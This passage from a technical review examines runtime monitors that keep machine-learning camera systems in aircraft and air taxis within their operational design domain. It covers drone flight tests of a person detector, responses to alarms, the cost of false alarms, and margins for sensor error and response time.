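The OMS monitor was weakest where the detector failed most. In the heaviest noise, it caught errors on 4.7% of images and missed them on 76.9%. Only 36% of the images it rejected contained errors, compared with 81.6% of all images at that noise level, so rejecting images at random would have worked better. The monitor examines bounding boxes, and the detector probably produced none in most of these images. A rule that treats an empty output as a failure would presumably catch many of the missed errors.

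### Flight tests with a camera that detects people

Torens and colleagues tested in-flight monitoring on a different task, checking whether anyone is standing on an air taxi's landing site. Their detector searches images from a downward-facing camera for people. In October 2022, they flew a six-rotor drone in place of the air taxi at DLR's test centre near Cochstedt in Germany, with mannequins in place of people.

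| Parameter | Limits for the whole operation (OD) | Limits for the detector (ODD) | Why it matters to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | People cover fewer pixels from higher up |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | Fast flight can blur the image |
| Camera angle | Within 45° | Within 10° | People look different from the side |
| Area | The airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield | The background stays similar |

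Torens and colleagues chose the narrower limits from the available training data and engineering judgement. Even altitude took some work to monitor, because the satellite receiver gives height relative to a mathematical model of the Earth's shape. To get height above the ground, the software looked up the terrain's height in a stored map and subtracted it. A second monitor calculated the four image measures. A software switch marked the detector's output as trustworthy only if both monitors' checks passed.

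The drone made twelve flights and recorded 6,993 images. Most flights followed the same route at 5 metres per second, but on several, Torens and colleagues deliberately broke a limit by flying at 10 or 80 metres, flying at 15 metres per second, or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand.

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled images | 0.74 | 0.51 |
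| Labelled images inside the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Here, the written limits separated good performance from bad far better than in the runway experiment. The size of the violations probably explains much of the difference. The highest flight was 30 metres above the limit and the camera was tilted 35 degrees too far, so people looked quite unlike those in the rest of the images. The tests show that the detector performs poorly somewhere outside its ODD, but not that its performance drops at the limits of 50 metres and 10 degrees.

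The flights inside the ODD were also all at about 5 metres per second and between 20 and 40 metres up, so they provide no evidence about flights at 10 metres per second or at 50 metres. Even inside the ODD, the detector missed 13% of the mannequins, and each miss could lead the drone to land on someone. Torens and colleagues point out that a drone can hover and look again, though the detector may well make the same mistake on repeated images of the same scene.

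For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Altitude, speed and camera angle were all within their limits, so the fault could only be detected from the image. Brightness, saturation and entropy were much the same as on the other flights, but the amount of edges never exceeded 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 without the tape, so a threshold between those values would have perfectly separated the taped flight from the others. The tape was an easy case, though. The frosted blur in the runway experiment suggests that a partly dirty lens would be harder to detect.

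The trials tested monitoring but not the response to it, because the monitors' results went to a screen on the ground and not to the autopilot. The monitors also shared an onboard computer with the detector, so one hardware fault could have disabled both. Torens and colleagues don't report how many images the ODD filter removed, so readers can't calculate how much availability was lost in exchange for the improvement.

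### What should follow an alarm

A monitor protects an aircraft only if someone or something can take over when the monitor rejects the network's output. EASA's guidance, as Torens and colleagues describe it, provides for disabling the machine-learning constituent and switching to a recovery function. The system should also warn the user of unsafe operating conditions early enough for the user to act. In the air taxi design, the pilot is the recovery function. A warning light comes on, a counter shows how many images in the last 30 seconds were outside the ODD, and the pilot can still look at the camera picture.

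An aeroplane on approach has fewer options than a drone because it cannot stop and hover. A sensible response would depend on what else is working:

1. The system stops using the camera's position immediately, so that a suspect measurement cannot steer the aircraft.
2. If another approved source of guidance is available, the approach continues on that source.
3. If there is none, but the pilots can see the runway and conditions permit a manual landing, they take over.
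4. Otherwise they go around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away, then trying again or diverting to another airport.

The second option may be unavailable when the crew needs it. In the design by Thys and colleagues, the camera takes over only after satellite navigation has failed, so an alarm would leave the crew with only inertial guidance. The ODD monitor would also have lost its best position data, so developers have to decide in advance whether it may continue with inertial data and for how long.

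#### Why false alarms affect safety

A false alarm can be harmful even though it only makes the system more cautious. It can lead to a go-around, which is a demanding manoeuvre close to the ground and sometimes close to other traffic, or to a sudden handover, which gives the crew extra work at a busy moment. Torens and colleagues note that if an air taxi's detector reports a person who isn't there, the aircraft can use another landing site or wait, but it may run out of alternatives. An attacker could also trigger false reports at many sites at once.

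Whether a monitor reduces risk depends on the balance between the two:

errors caught × harm of an uncaught error > false alarms × harm of an unnecessary response.

In the runway experiment, the three monitors together rejected about three correct images for each error they caught. With a good detector, the ratio would be much worse. Suppose a detector fails on one approach in 10,000, the limit that Durand and colleagues used, and a monitor catches every failure but raises a false alarm on 1% of the other approaches. In 10,000 approaches, crews would respond to about 100 false alarms and one real alarm. The monitor would reduce overall risk only if an unnecessary response were less than a hundredth as harmful as an uncaught failure. Crews who had experienced only false alarms might also begin to ignore alarms.

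The limit on false alarms per image has to be stricter still. If the monitor wrongly rejected one image in 1,000, independently of the others, 59% of approaches with 900 images each would have at least one false alarm. Designers can avoid this by warning the crew only after several rejected images in a row. This delays real alarms slightly, and it helps less if false alarms occur in runs, for example while a cloud's shadow crosses the runway.

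The opposite problem is a monitor that keeps switching the camera off and on as the aircraft repeatedly crosses a limit. Torens and colleagues ask whether a disabled function should be allowed to return at all. If it cannot, one brief excursion ends its use for the rest of the approach. If it can, the system should probably first require the aircraft to stay well inside the domain for some time.

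#### Leaving room for sensor error and response time

A monitor that compares a measured value directly with the ODD's limit will often react too late. If the sensor's errors are equally likely in both directions, an aircraft exactly at the limit would pass the check half the time. And even if the alarm is immediate, the aircraft keeps moving while the crew responds. For an upper limit, the monitor should therefore raise the alarm at

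ODD limit − possible sensor error − (rate of change × response time).

The monitor has to allow for a sensor error that the real error rarely exceeds, because an average would be too small. A height error of 10 metres makes the vertical path angle uncertain by 0.1 degrees at 3 nautical miles from the aiming point, so the monitor would have to narrow Cappi and colleagues' range of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees to 2.3 to 3.7. Within about 700 metres of the aiming point, the same height error makes the angle uncertain by at least 0.8 degrees. Even an aircraft measured at exactly 3 degrees might then be outside the limits, so the monitor could never confirm that it was inside. A monitor for the last part of the approach needs a more accurate height, for example from a radio altimeter.

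The allowance for response time also varies with distance and from one parameter to another. An aircraft that sinks one metre per second too fast changes its path angle by about 0.01 degrees each second at 5 kilometres and by about 0.06 degrees at one kilometre. Roll can change by several degrees in one second, so a margin large enough for a crew to react could use up the whole permitted 10 degrees. It may be better for the software to discard images taken during a brief roll excursion and bridge the gap with inertial data.

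The aircraft leaves the domain at the near end of the cone on every successful approach, so designers can plan for the pilots or another landing function to take control before that point, without an alarm. An airliner flying at 70 metres per second needs 70 metres for each second of response time.

Margins inside the ODD shrink the usable domain. Giving the model a wider domain than its constituent avoids this. For example, if the model has proved reliable from 2.1 to 3.9 degrees, a monitor with an error of at most 0.1 degrees can set its alarm limits at 2.2 and 3.8 and still keep the model within its tested range. The developer needs more data for this approach, but it avoids the extra alarms that margins inside the ODD would cause.

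To choose such limits, a developer would have to know how the system behaves just inside and just outside them. Torens and Gupta (2025) outline a simulation for this purpose in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*. Their planned tools would use one formal description of the ODD to generate both the monitor and a set of test scenarios at the domain's edges, with rain, snow, fog and changing daylight. They have not yet published results.
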